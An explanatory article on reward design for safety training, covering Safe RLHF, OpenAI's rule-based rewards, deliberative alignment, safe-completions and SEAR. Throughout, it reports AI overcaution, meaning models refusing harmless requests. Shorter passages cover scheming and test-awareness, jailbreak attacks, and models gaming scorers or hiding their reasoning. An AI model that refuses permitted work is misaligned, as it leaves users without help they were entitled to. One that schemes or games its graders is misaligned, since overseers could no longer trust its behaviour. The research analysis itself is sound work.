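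Kim and Kim suggest that stock statements lead a model to link refusing with superficial features of a request, such as the word "shoot". They trained chatbots on example answers, so the result may not carry over to reward models. It still gives developers a reason to include refusals with varied wording and specific explanations in their preference pairs.

### Whether a needless refusal has a cost

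In Safe RLHF, the cost model measures harm, and refusing to explain how to kill a Python process harms nobody. Any direct penalty for such a refusal would have to come from the reward model. The cost model can even raise the refusal's overall score, because an answer's score keeps rising as its cost falls further below zero.

Suppose a harmless question sounds alarming. A good answer has a helpfulness score of 3 and a cost of −1, and a refusal has a helpfulness score of −2 and a cost of −5. Both are safe. At λ = 1, the good answer earns more. At λ = 1.5, the refusal does:

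| Answer | R − λC at λ = 1 | R − λC at λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 4 | 4.5 |
| Refusal | 3 | 5.5 |

The refusal scores higher once λ passes 1.25, the same threshold as for the dangerous request in the earlier example. Because the multiplier is the same for every prompt, raising it to stop dangerous answers can also cause needless refusals. Those refusals lower the average cost, which can then stay within the limit even if the model gives a dangerous answer elsewhere.

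Peng and colleagues' penalty should help here, because it counts the cost of both safe answers as zero. The good answer then scores 3 and the refusal scores −2, whatever λ is. For the dangerous request, the refusal would still score higher once λ exceeded 2.5.

The labelling instructions also offer some protection because they ranked useful guidance above a bare refusal when both were safe. But BeaverTails consists of questions written to provoke harmful answers. Safe RLHF's training also included prompts unrelated to safety, though few of those probably resembled "kill a Python process". The cost model may therefore have had little chance to learn that a harmless question can contain alarming words.

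On *RewardBench* (2024), Beaver's cost model scored 81.8 on safety and its reward model only 29.4. The reward model's low score is to be expected, because labellers had to ignore morality when judging helpfulness. But the safety score combines harmful and harmless requests, so the cost model's high score doesn't show that it judges both well. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat also scored well despite favouring needless refusals.

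*Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that Beaver, the finished chatbot, refused 18.4% of the safe questions in XSTest and 13.6% of those in OKTest. The XSTest figure is between the ones Röttger and colleagues reported for Llama 2 with and without its original instructions, though the two studies may have counted refusals differently. There are no matching figures for Alpaca, the model that was trained to become Beaver. But Alpaca gave harmful answers to more than half of Dai and colleagues' evaluation prompts, so it probably refused few harmless ones, and most of Beaver's needless refusals probably came from its safety training.

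## OpenAI's rule-based rewards

OpenAI's rule-based rewards penalise needless refusals directly, which Safe RLHF did not do because its cost model measured only harm. The developer writes rules describing a good answer to each kind of request, has a language model check answers against them, and adds the result to an ordinary reward model's score. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) describe the method in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. OpenAI says in *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* that it has used the method since the launch of GPT-4, including for GPT-4o mini.

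### What went wrong with human labels

Labellers given vague safety instructions rely on their own opinions, and chatbots trained on their choices can become overcautious or judgmental. In one OpenAI experiment, some labellers ranking answers about self-harm preferred those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help people in other countries. Fixing such a problem or changing the safety policy often means relabelling the data or collecting more.

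To test their method, Mu and colleagues also trained a chatbot on labels from people who had detailed guidelines and months of experience with OpenAI's policies. The first version still refused every harmless request in the test set.

The reward model gave needless refusals almost the same score as helpful answers because of the mix of answers in its training data. Labellers rated four answers to each request, but only a third of the data for harmless requests included a refusal as a bad example. Refusals therefore appeared as good examples three times as often as they appeared as bad ones. This could have happened even if every label was correct. The safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data. The researchers corrected the mix by replacing a weaker answer to each harmless request with a refusal from a list of about 50.

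### From a written policy to a score

OpenAI's method starts with a content policy that sorts requests into categories. The paper's example policy covers erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. A behaviour policy then assigns each category one of three response types.

| Response type | Ideal answer | Example of a request |
|---|---|---|
| Hard refusal | A brief apology and a statement that the chatbot can't help | Write a malware program |
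| Soft refusal | A sympathetic apology that encourages the user to seek help but gives no methods | A user says they want to end their life |
| Comply | A full answer | Write a story in which the main character dies by suicide |

The researchers then wrote 21 short true-or-false statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology", "criticises the user's request or values" and "contains disallowed content". The rules specify which statements should be true for each response type. For example, encouraging the user to seek professional help is required in a soft refusal but undesirable in a hard one.

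A language model called the grader estimates the probability that each statement is true. Mu and colleagues split the policy into these statements because they found that language models judge narrow questions more accurately than they apply a long policy all at once. On average, the largest grader matched the researchers' own labels 93.6% of the time, and the smallest 43.8%. The researchers chose a grader trained only for helpfulness because it identified disallowed content more precisely. They labelled 518 answers by hand to tune the grader's instructions, and these were the only human safety labels the method used.

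The probabilities also combine into five overall grades, from "ideal" to "disallowed". All of these numbers are features, written φ, and each has a weight w:

total score = helpful-only score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

To set the weights, the researchers had a language model write four answers of known quality to each of about 6,700 requests. For a request that calls for a hard refusal, these might be one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one answer with the disallowed content. For each better answer A and worse answer B, the loss is

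loss = max(0, 1 + total(B) − total(A))

The loss is zero once the better answer scores at least one point higher than the worse one. Each response type has only 18 to 23 weights, so fitting them takes a few minutes on a laptop, and about 300 requests per category are enough. If the policy changes, the developer can edit the rules and refit the weights without collecting new human comparisons.

### Overruling the helpful-only model

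Suppose a user asks for malware. The helpful-only reward model gives 3 to an answer that supplies it and −1 to a brief refusal, so the rules must add more than 4 points in favour of refusing for the refusal to score higher. They must add at least 5 to bring the loss to zero.

Take just two features, the probability that an answer is ideal and the probability that it is disallowed. The grader gives the refusal a 0.9 probability of being ideal and no chance of being disallowed. It gives the malware a 0.9 probability of being disallowed and no chance of being ideal. If the weight for "ideal" is 2, the refusal gains 1.8 and its total is 0.8. The result then depends on the weight for "disallowed":

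| Weight for "disallowed" | Points the rules add in favour of refusing | Total for the malware | Total for the refusal | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| −3 | 4.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| −4 | 5.4 | −0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |

With the first weight the malware still wins. With the second the refusal wins, but by less than the required margin.

Because the method adds the two scores, a high enough helpfulness score can outweigh the rules. With the weights in the last row, the rules can favour the refusal by at most 6 points, even if the grader is certain about both answers, so a dangerous answer that the helpful-only model scored 7 points above the refusal would get the higher total. The fitted weights are large enough to outweigh the differences in helpfulness score in the fitting data, but a chatbot may produce answers with larger differences during training.

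OpenAI sorted its training requests automatically, and a sorting mistake can reward a needless refusal, as with Meta's tags for Llama 2. Human labellers agreed with 96% of the soft-refusal labels, 90% of the hard-refusal labels and 85% of the comply labels.

### How the chatbots compared

Mu and colleagues trained three chatbots of about GPT-4's size with PPO. The first used only helpfulness data, the second also used the corrected human safety labels, and the third used the rules instead of those labels. Researchers who knew the policy well then judged the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them.

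| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the first two columns, 2ab / (a + b), which is low if either is low. The chatbot trained with rules beat the one trained on human labels because it refused far fewer harmless requests. For example, the chatbot trained on human labels refused a request for the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball, while the one trained with rules answered it.

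The rule-trained chatbot leads the helpful-only one by just 1.3 points, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8, so the lead could be due to chance. But F1 understates the difference in safety. Only 70 of the 353 test requests called for a refusal, and the published error margins suggest that the first column also covers answers to harmless requests. If all the unsafe answers were to those 70 requests, the helpful-only chatbot answered about a third of them unsafely and the rule-trained one about one in seven.

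A larger automated test used 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat. The grader found unsafe content in 31% of the helpful-only chatbot's answers, 4% of the rule-trained chatbot's and 0.2% of those from the chatbot trained on human labels. This grader checks the same statements that the rules reward, so its mistakes could make the rule-trained chatbot look safer than it is. Llama Guard 2, a separate safety classifier from Meta, ranked the three in the same order.

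On the 198 safe XSTest questions that the policy covered, the rule-trained and helpful-only chatbots each refused 0.5%, and the one trained on human labels refused 4.5%. The rules removed most of the unsafe answers while adding few needless refusals. A developer who cared much more about unsafe answers than about needless refusals might still choose the human labels, since F1 weights the two equally.

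### Adding rules to other reward models

The researchers also added rules to reward models that already favoured refusals, and used the combination to train a smaller chatbot. The rules reduced needless refusals by 16 percentage points with a reward model trained on human safety data, and by about 10 points with one trained on outdated safety data. In the second case, they also made the chatbot safer. A developer can therefore correct an existing reward model without discarding its data.

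Further experiments changed one part of the method at a time. Smaller graders left safety about the same but produced more needless refusals, partly because a complete and accurate answer is harder to recognise than a brief apology. When the smallest grader supplied the features, the total score ranked a flawed answer above the ideal one in 33% of comparisons on harmless requests, but in only 5% on requests that called for a hard refusal.

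Weights set by hand generally led to more needless refusals than fitted ones. Leaving out the helpful-only score on safety-related requests also increased needless refusals slightly. Changing the ratio of hard-refusal to harmless requests in training traded safety against over-refusal. The researchers also cut the human safety data to 518 answers, the number they had labelled for the rules. The resulting chatbot did slightly worse than the rule-trained one on both safety and over-refusal, although different people had labelled the two sets.

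The rules produce the refusal that the developer describes, which may not be the best one. OpenAI's hard refusal may contain only an apology and a statement of inability. Participants in the study by Zheng and colleagues liked flat refusals least, and Kim and Kim found that training small models on stock refusals made them refuse more harmless questions. OpenAI has since begun to reward safe partial answers.

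### A judge that reads the policy

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (December 2024) describes a different way to turn a written policy into a reward. The company used it for its o-series models, which reason in writing before they answer. A judge model reads the relevant part of the policy and scores the answer, so there are no separate statements with fitted weights.

Training starts with a reasoning model that has learned only to be helpful. OpenAI gives it a request together with the relevant safety rules and collects its reasoning and answer. The judge filters out poor examples. OpenAI then removes the rules from the prompts and trains the model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall and apply the rules without seeing them. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the same judge scores new answers. None of these steps requires people to write or label answers.

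In OpenAI's example, a user sends an encoded message asking how a pornographic website can take payments that the police can't trace. The o1 model decodes the message, identifies the attempt to trick it, compares the request with the policy on facilitating wrongdoing, and refuses. A chatbot trained only on scores would have to infer that policy from examples.

*Deliberative alignment*, an explainer from the AI safety education organisation BlueDot, adds that during reinforcement learning the judge sees the request and the final answer but not the reasoning. Rewarding reasoning that looks good could teach a model to hide its real reasons. The safety reward model for DeepSeek's R1, however, scores both the reasoning and the answer.

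OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro and refused fewer of XSTest's safe questions. The comparison doesn't isolate the training method, because o1 also reasons at length before answering and the others don't.

AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calls the technique good work in *On Deliberative Alignment* but worries about using a model to judge its own outputs during training, because training can entrench and spread any mistake in the setup. OpenAI checks the results against human judgements, but only outside the training loop. A judge that applied a refusal rule too strictly would train the chatbot to do the same, and a test that used that judge would not detect the error.

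OpenAI has since extended the method beyond refusals to scheming. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* describes versions of o3 and o4-mini that learned to reason about written rules against scheming. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of tests for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Rare but serious failures remained, and some of the improvement may have come from the models recognising they were being tested.

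OpenAI has published less about its newer models. Its *Safety overview* (2026), which introduces GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and refuses fewer harmless ones. The overview doesn't attribute this to rule-based rewards or deliberative alignment. It does say that OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk, so the right response type depends on who is asking as well as on the request.

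### Preference labels from recorded rules

Rules can also produce ordinary preference pairs. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026), a language model describes each request and answer using fixed attributes, such as the topic, whether the user wants step-by-step instructions, and whether the answer is a refusal. Eight rules turn the attributes into one of five verdicts, ranked from best to worst:

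1. Helpful compliance
2. Justified refusal
3. Partial compliance
4. Unjustified refusal
5. Harmful compliance

The system marks the answer with the better verdict as chosen. It stores every step, so anyone who disagrees with a label can find the attribute or rule that produced it.

The researchers used 465 of these pairs to train Gemma-4-12B, an open Google model, with DPO. Over five training runs, the trained model refused an average of 40.8% of OR-Bench's hard harmless prompts and 85.0% of its harmful ones. Lyu and Rahmani don't treat these figures as evidence of an improvement, and we can't tell how much the training changed without the original model's refusal rates.

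They also compared the rules with a judge model on 443 of the pairs. The judge was the same language model that had assigned the attributes, but this time it judged each answer directly. It reversed the rule-based preference in 93 pairs.

| Labels | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 40.5% | 85.0% |
| Judge model | 45.6% | 84.8% |

The 5.1-point difference on harmless prompts was consistent across training runs, but the difference on harmful prompts was too small to distinguish from chance. Lyu and Rahmani call the comparison exploratory, and they designed it after seeing the main experiment's results. They also took the pairs from those selected for the rule-based system, so the results don't show how rules and judge models compare in general. The chatbot trained on the judge's labels refused more harmless prompts, even though the judge preferred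 a helpful answer in 430 of the 443 pairs and the rules did so in only 357. This makes it hard to attribute the difference to the rules being more tolerant of helpful answers.

A computer check proved that no two of the eight rules can give conflicting verdicts on the same answer, but the rules can still be wrong. They treat chemistry as a sensitive topic even when the request is safe, and any request for a method on a sensitive topic as one to refuse. If a child asked how to make a baking-soda volcano and the language model labelled the topic as chemistry, a refusal would count as justified and a helpful answer as harmful.

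The attributes can also be wrong. Six people labelled 200 requests for comparison. Among the requests that could be scored, the language model marked 43 as asking for step-by-step instructions when the people's most common answer was that they did not. It never made the opposite mistake. On a sensitive topic, this error can cause a needless refusal to be counted as justified. For eight other requests, all harmful ones about self-harm, the language model declined or offered support instead of filling in the attributes. Mu and colleagues used a grader without safety training, which makes such failures less likely.

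### When the rules are ambiguous

People and models still have to interpret written rules, even though the rules are meant to replace labellers' personal opinions. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues tested how consistently language models apply OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public rules for how its models should behave. They generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as following a user's instructions and giving honest business advice.

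Three judge models, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the whole document and decided whether answers from OpenAI's models complied with it. Depending on the pair, two judges agreed on 67.5% to 76.8% of 5,000 answers. Claude flagged 48.1% of the answers as violations or unclear cases, and the other two each flagged about 36%. Judges flagging answers at random at those rates would agree about half the time. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, was 0.42.

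In one disagreement, a user had asked the chatbot to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in modern slang and emojis for friends on social media, and the chatbot declined. Gemini judged that the refusal followed the rules, because they allow a model to push back when a request goes against the user's interests. Claude judged that it broke the rules, because they let users transform their own material. Rewards based on these two judgments would train the chatbot in different directions.

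Sometimes no answer seems to satisfy the rules. The Model Spec tells models to assume that users have good intentions but also restricts dangerous information, so refusing a risky research question may break the first rule and answering it may break the second. Zhang and colleagues found more signs of such conflicts where OpenAI's models behaved differently from one another. By majority vote of the judges, all five models failed on 9.7% of the requests where the models' behavior differed most, compared with 0.7% of those where it differed least.

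Rules can also be too coarse to separate a good refusal from a poor one. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, all of OpenAI's models declined to explain how to make a gun. Some suggested other ways to stay safe and others did not, but the judges rated all the answers as equally compliant with the rules. If compliance were the only reward, training would not favour the more useful refusals.

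These figures probably overstate the problem for everyday use, since the researchers designed the requests to be difficult. They are also more relevant to deliberative alignment, in which a judge interprets policy text, than to rule-based rewards, because it is much easier to judge whether an answer contains an apology than whether it respects the user's interests. But OpenAI still has to decide which requests call for that apology. Its automatic sorting agreed with human labellers 85–96% of the time, which shows that this decision is open to dispute even under a detailed policy.

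Mu and colleagues limit their claims to behaviour that people can break down into explicit, easily judged statements. They expect the method to be harder to use for judging essay quality, and suggest that rules could forbid slang while human preferences cover coherence. Some choices about refusals, such as whether a dark joke is acceptable or how much general information to give about a dangerous subject, are also harder to break down this way than whether a response contains an apology.

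## Mixed rewards: OpenAI's safe-completions and the competing-rewards experiment

With rule-based rewards, OpenAI first decides whether a request calls for a full answer, a soft refusal or a hard refusal. None of these suits a dual-use request, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. For GPT-5, OpenAI began to reward each answer for being both safe and helpful, without first deciding whether the chatbot should comply. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes this safe-completions method.

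### Judging the answer instead of the request

In their main example, a user asks for the electrical specifications for igniting a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The user might be planning a fireworks display or building a bomb. OpenAI's o3, which had learned either to comply or to refuse, supplied the figures when the request read like an engineering exercise. When the researchers asked for the same information more bluntly, o3 said only that it couldn't help. Its decision depended on what the wording suggested about the user, although the figures were equally dangerous both times.

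GPT-5 declined to give the figures even when the request read like an engineering exercise. It pointed the user to fire-safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets, and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers or a circuit template with symbols instead of numbers. A licensed professional would get less from this than from o3's answer, so in this case the new method made the chatbot more cautious.

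OpenAI also rewrote its content policy on crime. The test used to be whether the user wanted advice or instructions for wrongdoing, and is now whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. A chatbot may now describe in broad terms how car thieves work, but may not give steps that a thief could follow. Explicit intent still matters. If a user says they want to blow up a building, the chatbot should refuse to give even general information.

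Training builds on deliberative alignment, but the example answers take one of three forms: a direct answer, general guidance without operational details (partial compliance), or a refusal that gives a brief reason and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning with a new reward then refines the model's behaviour.

### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

One reward model scores the answer's safety from 0 to 1 and another scores its helpfulness on the same scale. Both read only the request and the final answer, not the reasoning. The reward is

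reward = helpfulness × safety

An answer gets a safety score of 0 if it seriously violates the policy, 1 if it follows the policy, and something in between if the violation is borderline.

An answer can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked, which Yuan and colleagues call direct helpfulness. When the policy rules out the literal request, an answer can still earn a high score by serving the user's wellbeing or underlying goals, for instance by explaining the refusal and offering a safe alternative. In one training example, a user asks whether they can pay for gum and walk out of a shop with earbuds hidden in their bag. The chatbot declines, mentions the legal consequences and suggests saving up for the earbuds.

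The table compares this reward with a weighted average of the same two scores. The scores are invented for illustration.

| Answer to a dangerous request | Helpfulness | Safety | Product | Average, counting helpfulness twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer, unsafe | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Partial answer, safe | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Bare refusal | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.47 |

Both methods rank the partial answer first, but the average ranks the unsafe answer above the refusal. This matters most early in training, when the model may not yet write good partial answers. If it produces only full answers and bare refusals, the average trains it to comply with the dangerous request, while the product trains it to refuse.

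With these scores, the unsafe answer scores higher than the refusal whenever helpfulness has more than about 56% of the weight in the average. OpenAI's rule-based rewards, which add scores together, carry a similar risk. If helpfulness and safety are multiplied instead, a safety score of zero makes the reward zero, however helpful the answer is.

Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores also penalises needless refusals. When a programmer asks how to kill a Python process, a full answer might score 1 on both and receive a reward of 1, while a bare refusal might receive 0.2. Under Meta's switching rule for Llama 2, a good answer to a harmless request had no such advantage if the request had a safety tag.

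Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as helping as much as possible while strictly following the policy, but their formula is less strict. An answer with a helpfulness of 1 and a safety of 0.7 earns 0.7, more than the 0.6 earned by the fully safe partial answer. Because the formula multiplies the two scores, safety overrides helpfulness only when the safety score is close to zero. Squaring the safety score would set a firmer limit, cutting the borderline answer's reward to 0.49.

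### Safe-completions against refusal training

In a controlled comparison, the researchers trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one to either comply or refuse and the other with safe-completions. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, although those two differ in many other ways.

Each model gave four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. Two-thirds of the prompts concerned illicit activity. A language model classified the apparent intent behind each prompt as benign, dual-use or malicious and graded each answer as safe or unsafe. It then rated the helpfulness of the safe answers from 1 to 4.

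| Intent | Safety, controlled comparison | Helpfulness, controlled comparison | Safety, GPT-5 Thinking against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | About the same | Slightly higher | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Slightly higher | 9 points higher |
| Malicious | About the same | More than 1 point higher | 10 points higher |

The helpfulness ratings cover only answers that the grader judged safe, so the large gain on malicious prompts doesn't mean that the chatbot was helping criminals. On this scale a bare refusal gets 1, safety advice gets 2, and a useful alternative gets 3. A model that replaced bare refusals with explanations and alternatives would gain a point or more. The training also rewarded such answers, so the measure favours safe-completions. The classifier also tended to label ambiguous prompts malicious, and some of those may have deserved a partial answer.

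In the controlled comparison, safe-completions did slightly worse than refusal training on malicious prompts about illicit activity. Yuan and colleagues argue that the extra failures were probably minor, since a separate grader generally found the method's unsafe answers less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, for example, the grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. On the same prompts, the two models from the controlled comparison were equally safe, but the one trained with safe-completions was about half a point more helpful.

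Human reviewers also compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. Three to five people judged each pair without seeing OpenAI's policy. They could rate two answers as equally helpful, so the helpfulness percentages don't add up to 100.

| Model | Answers rated safe | Comparisons in which it was more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled, safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
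| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

Clearly unsafe answers fell by a third in the controlled comparison and by half between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. Reviewers also preferred the safe-completion models when asked which answer better balanced helpfulness against harm. These judgements are stronger evidence than the automatic grades because they don't rely on OpenAI's graders or policy. The preference for more helpful answers is unsurprising, since users like partial compliance much more than refusals.

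The controlled comparison changed both the example answers and the reward, so it supports the method as a whole but doesn't separate the effect of multiplying the scores from the effect of teaching the model to give partial answers.

### What OpenAI's 2026 system cards report

According to OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a short summary of the research, the company used the method in both the reasoning and chat versions of GPT-5. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still has a section on "safe completions". Its brief account of training gives no formula for the reward, so it is unclear whether OpenAI still multiplies the two scores.

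The main measure in that section is the safe completion rate, which is how often the model's answer and actions follow OpenAI's policy. A bare refusal follows the policy, so a high rate doesn't show that the model gives useful partial answers. OpenAI plots helpfulness on legitimate requests separately.

The table gives more detailed figures for biology, combining the Astra results with those in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The scores for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are the same in both documents, so the test probably didn't change.

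| Model | Severe-risk requests answered safely | Dual-use requests answered safely | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 90.0% | 92.1% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 96.1% | 95.5% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 95.8% | 92.6% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 91.1% | 98.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.8% | 97.0% | 97.8% |

GPT-5.4 refused 30% of the harmless biology requests. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only about 1%, but it also answered dual-use requests less safely. Astra was much safer than Sol, with about one percentage point more needless refusals. Improving safety and avoiding needless refusals still conflict from one version to the next, although Astra does better than GPT-5.4 on all three measures.

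These figures can't show whether a policy is itself too cautious. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, praises Astra's handling of difficult requests but raises the concern that very high scores on subjects such as eating disorders may reflect answers that don't serve the user well.

Other researchers have kept the distinction between complying and refusing. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that keeps the chatbot's refusals but steers them toward explanations and constructive alternatives. This gives users some of the indirect help that OpenAI rewards without partly answering the dangerous request.

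### Rewarding harmful reasoning and safe answers

Kim and Kumar (2026) combine rewards differently in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*. Their small model, SEAR-1.5B, reasons in writing before it answers. Training rewards it for reasoning about how to carry out harmful requests but then answering safely, and for being helpful and not refusing when the prompt is harmless.

Kim and Kumar suspect that a model's reasoning often just justifies a refusal it has in effect already decided on. They gave 1,000 harmful prompts to four open models. The models' reasoning seldom became harmful, but when it did, the final answers tended to become harmful too. Kim and Kumar wanted a model that could explore a dangerous reading of a request without acting on it. They expected this to help it recognise when a request only sounds dangerous.

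In one example, the prompt contains a guide to blackmailing someone with explicit images. SEAR starts planning the blackmail, notes that this is illegal, then refuses and suggests where a victim could find help.

The two competing rewards on harmful prompts are

reasoning reward = harmfulness of the reasoning, up to a maximum of 0.3

answer reward = 1 − harmfulness of the answer

Harmfulness is the highest score OpenAI's moderation tool gives in any category. The cap of 0.3 removes any incentive to make the reasoning more extreme than that.

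On harmless prompts, the reward is the average of two scores. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model scores the answer's general quality, and GPT-5-mini judges whether and how strongly the answer refuses. The second score is included because a general reward model may score a polite but needless refusal only slightly below a helpful answer. Suppose both scores run from 0 to 1, and Skywork gives the helpful answer 0.6 and the refusal 0.5. If GPT-5-mini gives the helpful answer 1 and the refusal 0, the averages are 0.8 and 0.25, and the gap grows from 0.1 to 0.55.

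Averaging works here because, for a harmless request, both scorers should rank the same answer highest. On a dangerous request, a low safety score has to be able to cancel out a high helpfulness score, so OpenAI multiplies the two.

### Giving each reward to the right part of the text

Kim and Kumar trained SEAR on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. Most of the harmless prompts came from UltraFeedback, and a tenth were OR-Bench requests that only sound harmful. The model wrote eight responses to each prompt, and training made responses with above-average rewards more likely.

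At first, the researchers added the two rewards together for harmful prompts and applied the total to the whole response. The answers soon became about as safe as they could get, but the reasoning kept getting more harmful. The harmful reasoning spread to harmless prompts and made those answers less helpful. The researchers then skipped responses whose answers were already fully safe, to focus training on the rest. This made the reasoning less harmful than before, because safe answers and safe reasoning tended to occur together.

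An example shows why a single total gives poor guidance:

| Response | Reasoning reward | Answer reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful reasoning, safe answer | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Safe reasoning, safe answer | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Harmful reasoning, partly harmful answer | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The last two responses get the same total, although one needs different reasoning and the other needs a safer answer. In the final version, Kim and Kumar applied the reasoning reward only to the reasoning and the answer reward only to the answer. The harmfulness of the reasoning rose moderately during training and then levelled off, while the answers stayed safe.

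### How SEAR compared with other models

The researchers measured safety with two automated attacks that try to make a model comply with harmful requests. In one, another language model keeps rewriting the request until it gets past the target model's restrictions. The other uses the target model's internal calculations to find text that weakens those restrictions. The researchers measured over-refusal by how often each model answered harmless prompts from three collections, including XSTest.

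They combined the two rates, a and b, in a quadratic mean:

score = √((a² + b²) / 2)

| Model | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Reward for safe answers only | 0.892 |
| Both rewards added together | 0.910 |
| SEAR-1.5B, separate rewards | 0.930 |
| TARS-7B | 0.909 |

The first three models had the same starting point, training prompts and scorers. The version with a reward only for safe answers reproduces TARS, an earlier method that Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*. SEAR also beat the published TARS-7B, which has more than four times as many parameters.

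The combined score is an odd choice for measuring a trade-off, because a quadratic mean is higher when the two rates are uneven, for a given average. A model that refused everything would score 0.71, more than one that got 70% of each kind of prompt right. The F1 score that OpenAI used for rule-based rewards would give the first model zero. SEAR's combined score of 0.930 is high enough to limit this problem, because neither rate can exceed 100% and so both must be at least 85%. For the model rewarded only for safe answers, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 77%. Kim and Kumar plot the separate rates on a chart rather than listing them.

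All three versions used the average of Skywork and GPT-5-mini on harmless prompts, so SEAR's advantage over the other two comes from how training handled harmful prompts. The experiment doesn't show how much the refusal judge helped, since there was no version without it. Each score also comes from a single model, made by averaging the weights of four training runs, so it's hard to tell whether a difference of 0.02 is due to chance.

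In another test, the researchers replaced the start of each model's reasoning with harmful text from an unrestricted model. The moderation tool then scored the safety of the final answers.

| Model | Fortress prompts | ClearHarm prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.677 | 0.610 |
| Reward for safe answers only | 0.769 | 0.869 |
| Both rewards added together | 0.798 | 0.894 |
| SEAR-1.5B | 0.815 | 0.901 |

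SEAR was the best at returning to a safe answer, but only slightly better than the version that added the rewards. The largest Qwen3 model tested, with 32 billion parameters, scored 0.659 on Fortress and 0.752 on ClearHarm, so size alone doesn't provide this ability.

Harmful reasoning is itself a risk if users can read it, as they can when they run an open model on their own computers. DeepSeek's safety reward model for R1 penalises dangerous reasoning, whereas SEAR's training encourages it up to the cap. SEAR is therefore better suited to a service that hides the reasoning.

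### When the graders are wrong

A combined reward depends on the accuracy of the scores that go into it. Suppose OpenAI's safety model wrongly gives some unsafe full answers a score of 1 and correctly gives the rest 0. If each answer has a helpfulness of 1, their average reward equals the share the model misses. That average exceeds a bare refusal's reward of 0.2 when the model misses more than 20% of these answers, but it exceeds a partial answer's reward of 0.6 only when the model misses more than 60%. Rewarding good partial answers therefore makes the method less sensitive to missed violations.

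The reverse is true for harmless requests. A full answer with a helpfulness score of 1 still beats a bare refusal as long as its safety score, even if wrongly low, stays above 0.2. But if a polite refusal with suggestions earns 0.6, the full answer loses to it when its safety score is below 0.6. An overcautious safety model could then train the chatbot to redirect people who should have received a direct answer. Developers need to check that the helpfulness model scores such redirections much lower when the request is harmless.

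The trained model may also learn to exploit a scorer's consistent mistakes. Refusal wording can mislead safety scorers, and OpenAI's helpfulness score rewards well-explained refusals, so an answer that refused politely and then supplied the dangerous details might score well on both safety and helpfulness. Human reviewers would probably have noticed if many of GPT-5 Thinking's answers did this, which is some reassurance.

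SEAR has less protection of this kind. Its answer reward depends on running the moderation tool on the answer without the request, and the tool might classify dry technical instructions as harmless. The test with replaced reasoning used the same tool, so it could miss the same mistakes.

One way to deal with unreliable scores is to give them less weight. Li, Chen and colleagues studied rewards that combine ratings on many safety rules. Rules whose ratings varied more tended to be worse at identifying the answers people preferred, so their method, ENCORE, gives those rules less weight. That makes sense when many rules are averaged, but OpenAI multiplies scores and has only one for safety. Reducing that score's influence would weaken its ability to veto unsafe answers, so a developer would have to improve the safety model instead.

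### When the prompts are in the wrong group

Safe-completions depend less on sorting prompts than the earlier methods did. OpenAI assigns each safety-related prompt to a category, such as privacy or illicit behaviour, which determines the rules for judging the answer, but it doesn't have to decide in advance whether the model should comply or refuse. If a harmless question is classed as safety-related, a full answer can still earn a reward of 1 and a bare refusal 0.2. A dangerous request that OpenAI fails to identify as safety-related is a bigger problem, because this reward wouldn't apply to it.

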